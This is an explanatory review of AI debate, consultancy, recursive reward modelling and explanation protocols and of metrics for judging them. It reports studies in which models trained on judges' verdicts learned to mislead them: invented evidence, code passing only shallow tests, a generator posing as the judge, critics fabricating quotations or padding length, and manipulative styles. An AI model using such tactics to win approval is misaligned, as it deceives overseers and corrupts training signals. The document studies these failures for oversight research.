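# What counts as success in AI debate and explanation protocols with human judges

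## What does the human judge decide in these protocols?

Researchers have proposed debate, recursive reward modelling and explanation protocols as methods for scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that people can neither do nor easily check. In each method, a person, called the judge, decides whether to accept something an AI system has produced, and AI systems supply material to help the judge decide. In some experiments, a weaker AI model acts as the judge.

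Human judges need help because of the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce what the predictor rates highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that sound truthful, whether or not they are. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of computer code written for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gave cases where the effects arrive late, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

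In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how much a person can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. A person can't demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can still recognise a good performance. For still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to find, even with an explanation. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too. Debate continues the exchange of criticisms until it reaches a point that the person can settle.

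### Debate

In the simplest form that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debate has five steps:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent learns to make its own win as likely as possible.

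"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The debate ends when one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty does not end it, because the judge could have felt certain before either passport argument while missing a fact that mattered.

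The judge decides a small question about passports rather than comparing Alaska and Bali in full. The beaches and the February weather may never come up, because the agents pursue a single line of argument, and an agent that drops its line (for example, if Alice switches to Hawaii) loses. The judge's verdict can answer the larger question only if each agent chose the strongest reply available and if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated the second condition as an empirical question, and they also used complexity theory to argue how hard a question a limited judge can decide.

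Later researchers changed what they ask the judge to decide. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to reward the agent who said the most useful true thing. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater one of two answers, one correct and one incorrect, and asked the judge to find the correct one. The judge could question both sides, stated a probability for each answer, and chose when to end the debate. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer. The experiment tests whether rewarding debaters for persuading the judge also helps the judge find the correct answer.

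A judge can also think one side argued better and still not accept its answer. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of that study, set out such a rule in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. If neither debater has made a complete case, the judge should leave the verdict at 50–50, even when one was clearer and answered every objection.

Some recent designs show the judge only one answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solved a mathematics problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the final answer was correct. A right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a win under that rule. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used an AI judge, but let the critic agree with the proposed answer if it found nothing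 wrong. "The judge picked the winner" can therefore refer to quite different decisions, so applying results from one design to another requires some care.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done as well after talking to one knowledgeable party. To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge sees the same two answers but talks to only one expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, and the judge does not know which ones. Judge and consultant alternate until the judge decides to stop. The researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much argument per round as in a debate.

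For the holiday question, consultancy would give the judge one adviser, assigned by coin toss to argue for Bali. The passport problem would come up only if the judge thought to ask about it.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates a single expert who cannot be trusted. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. A system that usually knows the answer would not normally argue for the wrong one half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and a condition in which the judge answers without help. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main comparison for the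 same reason. A finding that debate outperformed consultancy is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers ran.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues started from reward modelling, in which a person gives feedback on an AI agent's behaviour, a reward model learns the person's preferences from that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on the reward model. The person must be able to recognise a good result but need not know how to do the task. Recursive reward modelling is for tasks whose results are too hard for a person to evaluate unaided. The developer first trains an agent, *A*₁, on a simpler task that a person can evaluate alone. *A*₁ then helps the person evaluate the work of a more capable agent, *A*₂, and these evaluations become the reward for *A*₂. In general, agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps train agent *A*ₖ.

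In an example from Leike and colleagues, a person judges how good an AI-written fantasy novel is. Training requires many such judgments, and without help the person would have to read a whole book for each one. Assistant agents therefore summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person reads these reports and rates the novel, and the rating contributes to the reward for the agent that wrote it.

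The person judges both the novel and the assistants' help, such as whether a plot summary is good, because the assistants also learn from human feedback. Each assistant's task must be simpler than the task it helps to evaluate, and together the assistants must cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the dialogue, the novel-writing agent can write any dialogue, however bad, that raises its reward for other aspects of the novel. At higher levels, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies on assistants for the rest. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up from one level to the next.

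A debater wins when the judge sides with it, whereas an assistant in recursive reward modelling has no side to defend and earns its reward when the person rates its help as useful. The person may still rate bad help as useful.

### Explanation

In an explanation protocol, one AI system gives an answer with reasons and has no opponent. The judge decides whether to rely on the answer. Leike and colleagues made a general argument for asking for reasons: a bare yes or no may be as hard to check as to find, whereas an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

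Suppose an AI-written text gives the year a bridge opened, and a person must rate the text as accurate or inaccurate. An AI assistant tells the person that the year is correct, states how confident it is and gives a paragraph of reasons. The person can rely on this and rate the text as accurate, or look further.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its explanation, its confidence and its label for the claim. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This may be because people who see a label with reasons judge whether to trust the assistant, while people who see only evidence judge whether the claim is true.

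### A verdict can train a system or settle one case

A judge's verdict can serve as a training signal that, along with thousands of others, shapes how a system will behave in future. The same verdict can also decide what happens to one output, such as whether a programmer runs a piece of code or a reader believes an answer.

Irving and colleagues designed debate for training. They noted that after training, the agents can give their answers without debating. The person asking a question may then see no debate and depends on what the agents learned from earlier verdicts. Even during training, a person need not judge every debate, because a model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of them.

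Errors matter differently in training and in single decisions. In training, a false acceptance (a verdict that accepts a false claim) is particularly harmful because it rewards the system for flawed reasoning. Elasky and colleagues pointed out that rejecting a true claim only withholds a reward. For a single decision, the balance depends on the case, and rejecting a correct warning may do more harm than accepting a false one. Scattered mistakes can partly average out over many training examples, but not in a decision about one output. A person making that decision can, however, decline to give a verdict. Bowman was content for many debates to end without one, provided that the judge was right in those that did reach a verdict.

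Training also changes the outputs the judge has to evaluate. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments on mathematics, the AI judge stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, because it had learned to produce wrong answers that this judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer. A judge who does well on today's outputs may therefore do badly on those of a system trained against that judge's verdicts. In their 2024 study, which involved no such training, Kenton and colleagues described judge accuracy as a proxy for how useful a protocol would be as a training signal.

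### Ground truth and the knowledge gap

To find out whether a judge was right, an experimenter needs to know the correct answer, or ground truth, and hide it from the judge. Experiments therefore differ from the situation they are meant to inform, in which developers don't have the correct answers. If they did, they could train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics in 2026 because the answers were available, but kept them out of the debate training and used them only for measurement.

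Ground truth is sometimes uncertain. Michael and colleagues used reading comprehension questions and took the answer marked correct by each question's writer as the ground truth. The debaters, who had read the text, rated 10% of the questions as completely ambiguous. From the debaters' ambiguity ratings, the researchers estimated that even a fully informed judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. They added that outside an experiment, the right reading of an unclear question depends on who is asking and why. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a ground truth to consult.

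The experimenter must also give the debaters an advantage over the judge. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of relying on them to reason better. In their test, two debating programs saw a complete handwritten digit, while the judge program saw only the four or six pixels they revealed.

Michael and colleagues did the same with people and science fiction stories. Debaters read the story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. The judge read only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as verbatim. In the average debate between people, the quotations revealed 3.5% of the story. A penalty for prolonging the debate kept this share low, since an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole text. Because the stories were invented, judges could not rely on what they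 already knew, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The judge depended on better-informed debaters, as a person supervising a superior system would, and the researchers could still check the result.

Hiding the text from the judge only partly simulates a model that is more capable than its supervisor. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of story, notes that access to more information is only one way a future model may exceed its supervisor. A model might also reason better, and a judge who can use a well-chosen quotation might still be unable to follow a difficult proof. Elasky and colleagues observed that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit in these experiments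 came from retrieving evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before judges without expertise in them. They hid no text from the judges, so the gap between debater and judge came from the model's ability and the judges' lack of training. This kind of gap is closer to the case of interest but harder to measure, and it also meant that judges arrived with opinions. The researchers asked judges for their opinions beforehand and arranged for about half of them to start from a mistaken general belief, to separate what the debate changed from what people already thought.

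### Three candidate standards

Under the standard of agreement, a protocol works to the extent that the judge accepts the AI system's claims, whether or not they are true. Under the standard of accuracy, it works to the extent that the judge's verdicts match the ground truth. Under the standard of reasonable acceptance or rejection, it works when the judge bases the verdict on grounds the judge could examine and challenge, and would have reached a different verdict if those grounds had failed.

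## Is winning the judge's agreement a good measure of success?

Agreement is the easiest of the three standards to apply, because nobody needs to know the correct answer to measure it. When the system puts forward a single answer, the agreement rate is how often the judge accepts it. In a debate, the judge chooses between two sides, so the experimenter counts how often a particular debater wins.

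A judge's agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answer. This is a real advantage because, outside experiments, developers would have no correct answers to compare with the verdicts. But training on those verdicts teaches a system to win agreement, whether or not anyone has chosen agreement as the measure of success. If the judge agrees with a wrong answer, the training rewards the system for arguing for it.

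### Why agreement might follow the truth

The argument for using the judge's agreement to measure success in debate depends on the opponent. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim, a debater with a false answer will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes it. As debaters become more persuasive, those defending correct answers should then benefit more than those defending wrong ones, and the judge should make fewer mistakes. Researchers can test both predictions.

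Khan and colleagues provided the main early support. Their debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, and each debate ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers measured a debater's persuasiveness solely by its win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picked its answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, the debaters swapped sides on each question and the researchers averaged the two results. They converted win rates into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A debater with rating *E*₁ is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)) of its debates against one with rating *E*₂, so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

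Khan and colleagues mostly used best-of-*N* sampling to make debaters more persuasive. The debater wrote *N* versions of an argument, and another model, which like the judge could not see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. For some debaters, a third model criticised the draft and the debater revised it. Neither technique used the correct answers or changed the debating model.

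In a tournament among 20 debaters built on four language models, debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on separate questions, and the judge found the correct answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. The pattern also appeared with AI judges whose preferences were not used to select the arguments.

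Consultancy produced the opposite result. As consultants won more often, judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggested that models already argue well for correct answers after RLHF, so selecting for persuasiveness mainly improves their arguments for wrong ones. With highly persuasive debaters and consultants, judges choosing between two answers reached these accuracies:

| What the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
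|---|---|---|
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| No help | 60% | 48% |

These results show that persuasion and truth can go together, at least for questions about a short text, but the reason is not entirely clear. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness most, and a better model probably understands the story better as well as arguing better, so the ratings may partly have measured comprehension. Judges could also rely on quotations that the software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues expected that without such checks, a debater could invent a consistent story around the wrong answer and the judge could not detect this. They also pointed out that RLHF had inclined their models towards honesty, and that debate might work less well with a model that was trying to deceive.

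Choosing the best of several drafts also puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to win debates. The reward for a speech was the AI judge's expected confidence in the debater's side at the end of the debate. The researchers did not use correct answers as the reward, yet the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When they trained consultants to persuade the same judge, they found no such improvement.

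Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' arguments together, one for each answer, without letting the consultants respond to each other. This closed most of the accuracy gap with debate, but accuracy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive. Hearing both sides seems to help the judge, but persuasiveness may be linked to accuracy only when debaters can rebut each other.

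### When a system trains for approval alone

An early experiment shows what can happen when human evaluators judge a model that has no opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to small models. One set of models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote computer programs. People then graded outputs from before and after training without being told which was which.

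The 35 people who judged answers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. The judges' approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3 points in programming, but the outputs barely became more correct.

Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. In one question-answering experiment, evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In programming, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators were often confident when they made these mistakes. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed harder ones.

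The models were much weaker than current systems and the evaluators worked quickly, so the size of the effect may differ with newer models or evaluators who have more time. The result is important because it took so little to produce. Nobody instructed the models to mislead, and one of the reward models was trained on a large public collection of ordinary users' preferences.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking is winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It can be accidental or deliberate. If a judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, training will reward the system each time it happens to give one, and the system will give more of them.

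Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this in a simple setting without a critic. Small language models solved school mathematics problems, and a fixed AI judge rewarded them after seeing each solution but not the correct answer. Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge, and recorded how often the judge accepted answers in 11 of them. Acceptance rose by the end of training in all 11, yet average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points.

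In one combination, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so by the end at least 66 of every 100 answers were both wrong and accepted. The mistakes could be ordinary. In a solution from another combination, the model added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step was right, and one of the stronger judges accepted the solution.

To check whether the training could have taught the models anything, Wang ran it again, this time rewarding correct answers. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judge was the obstacle for that model. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even then, so its lack of progress may have had other causes.

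A better judge is only a partial solution. Wang found that judges who were initially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones tended to accept fewer wrong ones later. But the best judge in the main experiments still went from accepting about a fifth of wrong answers to about half.

A developer might try to catch judge hacking by using a second judge, as Khan and colleagues did when they tested their debaters on new judges. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict also scored well with a stronger judge, but they did so by learning to produce outputs that fooled it. The same outputs did well on a widely used benchmark with an AI judge.

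### Does a critic prevent it?

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested this in mathematics experiments by training with and without a critic. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the solutions (as the generator) and criticised them (as the critic), and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The generator received a share *r* of the judge's votes and the critic received the rest, 1 − *r*, so the generator needed solutions that would withstand criticism.

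The judge's agreement was a reasonable guide at first. Even without a critic, Kenton and colleagues saw reward and accuracy rise together early in training. When they instructed the generator to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered. Solving the problem was probably the easiest way to win the judge's agreement at that stage. Reward and accuracy diverged once the generator found an easier way.

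Without a critic, the generator learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic. It was doing this about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's instructions had not changed, but its assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not develop the same habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

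To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejected, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepted and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A judge cannot score well by accepting every answer, even when most are correct. The judge's score on this measure held up for longer with a critic.

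The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. It reached 77.3% with correct answers as the reward, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so does not know when to stop training.

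The comparison calls for some caution. It pooled three training runs without a critic and four with one, and the runs with a critic used different settings. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but acknowledged that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower learning might explain some of the delay in judge hacking, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

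Testing on new questions would not have revealed the problem. A system that has only memorised its training examples normally does badly on new ones. In these experiments, the gap in reward between training questions and new questions was smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it was based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. A habit that persuades the judge on one problem may therefore work on many others.

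### Critics can exploit the judge too

A critic wins when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained critics without a word limit. The critics wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words to keep the contest balanced, which also limited how fully a critic could explain a subtle error. They concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

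Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference; the reward had more influence. When instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It behaved much like a critic instructed to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both pointed out steps the generator really had skipped and complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

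The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. It invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the generator was allowed to reply, it became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn gave the judge a better basis for its verdict, but the players also used it for aggressive language and emphatic formatting.

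In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate test, the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to persuading the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

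Kenton and colleagues contrasted their findings with concurrent work by another team, which also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The other team's generator became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues pointed to a difference in how hard the problems were for each model. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they thought this was why that team had artificially restricted its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

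The two sets of results are compatible. Training a generator against a critic can favor correct solutions even if the critic sometimes wins unfairly. The answers can therefore improve while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. A developer who tracked only how often the judge agrees with the generator could mistake this for failure, or mistake judge hacking for success if there were no critic.

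The benefit of competition seems to come from an opponent that responds, as in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions, with no criticism of either, and asked which was better, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than runs without a critic.

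### Do people have the same weaknesses?

AI models were the judges in these training experiments, and people may make different mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, picked because readers had often thought that person guilty.

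The researchers produced 68 debates. Four were ordinary debates, one for each story. In the other 64, they rewrote one side's later speeches in a style that appeals to a known weakness in human judgment, such as the tendency to trust arguments that are longer or sound more technical. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit in some debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, so that they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

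To estimate the effect, they fitted this model:

logit *P*(*Y* = 1) = *α* + *βX*

*Y* is 1 when the participant chooses side A. *X* is +1 if side A used the manipulative style, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. The shift towards the manipulative side is ½[*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)], where *σ* converts each value back into a probability. The estimated shift was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Because the formula halves the difference, a side won about 17 points more often when it used the manipulative style than when its opponent did.

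Liu and colleagues tested four styles. The estimated effects of the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Each estimate drew on only a fraction of the participants, so the experiment supports an overall effect but doesn't show which styles cause it.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Speaking order looks like a larger problem than the manipulative styles. However, each story had a fixed order, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from how convincing the particular cases were. The first speaker won more often in both pairs of stories, which fits an effect of order, but four stories are too few to be sure.

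After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a manipulative style, and only 11% identified the type. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

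Two features of the design affect how far the result applies to debate. First, Liu and colleagues used AI judges to screen the manipulated debates, keeping a debate only if the change moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and moved none away from it. The 8.6-point shift is therefore an estimate for manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and a random selection might have had less effect. But training against a judge also selects whatever works, so in this respect the screening resembles the situation that worries researchers. Second, the experiment used instructions to produce these styles, so it did not test whether debaters would discover them on their own.

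The other feature is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original version. This kept the comparison controlled, but it removed the protection that debate should give the judge. An opponent who had seen the altered speech could have pointed out its padding or faulty reasoning. The study therefore shows that people are susceptible to presentation even when they hear both sides, but not how well they would do if the opponent could object to the presentation.

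### Persuasion without an opponent

Recent AI systems are also very good at winning agreement in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had been able to prepare, and could earn cash prizes for doing well.

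The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and appeared almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those restrictions, it led by 4.1 points. AI also influenced what people did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

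Political opinions can't be marked correct or incorrect, and changing someone's mind about a policy doesn't necessarily mislead them. The participants also heard only one side, so these results bear more directly on consultancy and explanation protocols than on debate. But they suggest that a system may win agreement partly by producing more material, which is one reason experimenters limit the length of arguments. Khan and colleagues gave debates and consultancies the same total word limit so that neither would benefit from volume alone.

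A panel that picks the winner of a debate may also be reacting to style. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1, an older model, argued against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates. Raters declared the model the winner 51.2% of the time. They generally scored it higher than the people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most matters of substance, such as evidence. The raters' own opinions also tended to move towards whichever side they had declared the winner. So if a judge believes the winning answer more strongly after a debate, that is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

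### What can an agreement rate measure?

The relation between agreement and accuracy is easy to write down. Let *p* be the share of the system's claims that are true, *a* the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of false claims that the judge accepts. Then:

- agreement rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- judge accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

If the judge accepts more true claims, agreement and accuracy both rise. If the judge accepts more false claims, agreement rises and accuracy falls by the same amount. An increase in agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge has become more accurate.

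Arnesen and colleagues found that an AI judge without special training agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The consultant was right in half of the sessions, so *p* = 0.5. A judge could reach that agreement rate by accepting every true claim and 44% of false ones, which would make it 78% accurate, or by accepting 72% of both, which would make it 50% accurate, no better than chance. The researchers trained their judge on human verdicts partly to correct this tendency to agree.

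In a debate between two copies of the same model, an overall win rate is even less informative, because the average over both copies is always 50%, however often the judge is right. When debaters differ, win rates can be used to rank them by how well they persuade a particular judge, as in the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran, and to check whether training is still having an effect. Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from different stages of training against each other. Generators from later stages won more often until about 40% of the way through training, after which improvement was inconsistent. The accuracy of the generator's answers levelled off at around the same point.

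A developer who knows roughly what share of claims are true (*p*) can also use the agreement rate to detect errors by the judge. The judge's error rate must be at least as large as the difference between the agreement rate and *p*. If experts check a sample and find that about 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 95% of all solutions must be wrong in at least 20% of cases, and one who accepts 10% must be wrong in at least 65%. This check would have exposed the critics that won nearly every contest by writing at length.

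An acceptance rate that matches the share of correct solutions does not show that the judge is accurate. If 75% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts exactly 75% may have accepted all the correct ones, or may have accepted many wrong ones and rejected an equal number of correct ones.

Asking judges how confident they are gives more information than counting wins. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran without questions from the judge, human judges were at least 75% confident in about 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. But the researchers could measure this accuracy only because they knew the answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators also reported high confidence, and they were more often confident about wrong outputs after the model had been trained on feedback. Before relying on wins or confidence, a developer needs evidence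 from questions with known answers that these measures correlate with correctness under the same protocol, with the same kind of judge, and after as much training as the system will receive.

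## How much does judge accuracy show?

Judge accuracy is the main result in most debate experiments. But a single percentage does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes, or how well the judge would have done without the protocol.

### Two protocols with the same accuracy

A judge can be wrong in two directions. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that the judge rejects. Suppose that a judge considers 100 true claims and 100 false claims under each of two protocols, with these results:

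| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 100 | 80 |
| False claims accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 20% |

A developer choosing by agreement would pick protocol A, while one choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. B is probably better for training a system, because A rewards twice as many false claims. A might be better for deciding whether to act on safety warnings, because under A the judge never dismisses a true one.

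The two protocols are equally accurate only because half the claims are true. If 90% of the claims were true and the judge's error rates stayed the same, A would be 96% accurate and B would still be 80% accurate. If 10% were true, A would be 64% accurate. Experimenters usually balance true and false answers, so their accuracy figures may not apply to a system that is right more or less than half the time.

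Elasky and colleagues had this problem because the models in their experiments solved different shares of the tasks, and because consultancy made judges more inclined to agree. They used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. With *TP*, *TN*, *FP* and *FN* as defined for the Matthews correlation coefficient, it is the average of two scores:

- for verdicts of "correct": 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)
- for verdicts of "incorrect": 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*)

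A judge who accepted every answer from a system that was right 90% of the time would be 90% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

### Confidence

A judge who gives probabilities can also be well or badly calibrated. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when 80% confident. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of claims, *p*ᵢ is the probability the judge assigned to claim *i* being true, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A judge who is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident scores 0.16. A judge who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A judge who is right 60% of the time but always 95% confident scores 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50%.

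The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the judge separates true claims from false ones. Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The experimenter groups verdicts by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. A judge who always answers 50% on a balanced test has no calibration error, even though those answers don't help anyone tell true claims from false ones. Michael and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they counted the probabilities judges gave at every turn. Debates between AI systems had the lowest calibration error, apparently because judges so often stayed between 50% and 60%.

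### What is the protocol better than?

The gain over a baseline is the judge's accuracy under the protocol minus accuracy in a comparison condition. Researchers have used three such conditions, and a protocol can do well against one and badly against another.

One baseline is the judge's prior belief. The judge answers, goes through the protocol and answers again, so the experimenter can see whether the protocol improved that judge's answer. The experimenter can also count how many judges changed to the right answer and how many changed to a wrong one. A net gain of 10 percentage points could mean that the protocol corrected 10 judges in 100 and misled none, or that it corrected 30 and misled 20. One weakness is that judges who were guessing may guess differently the second time.

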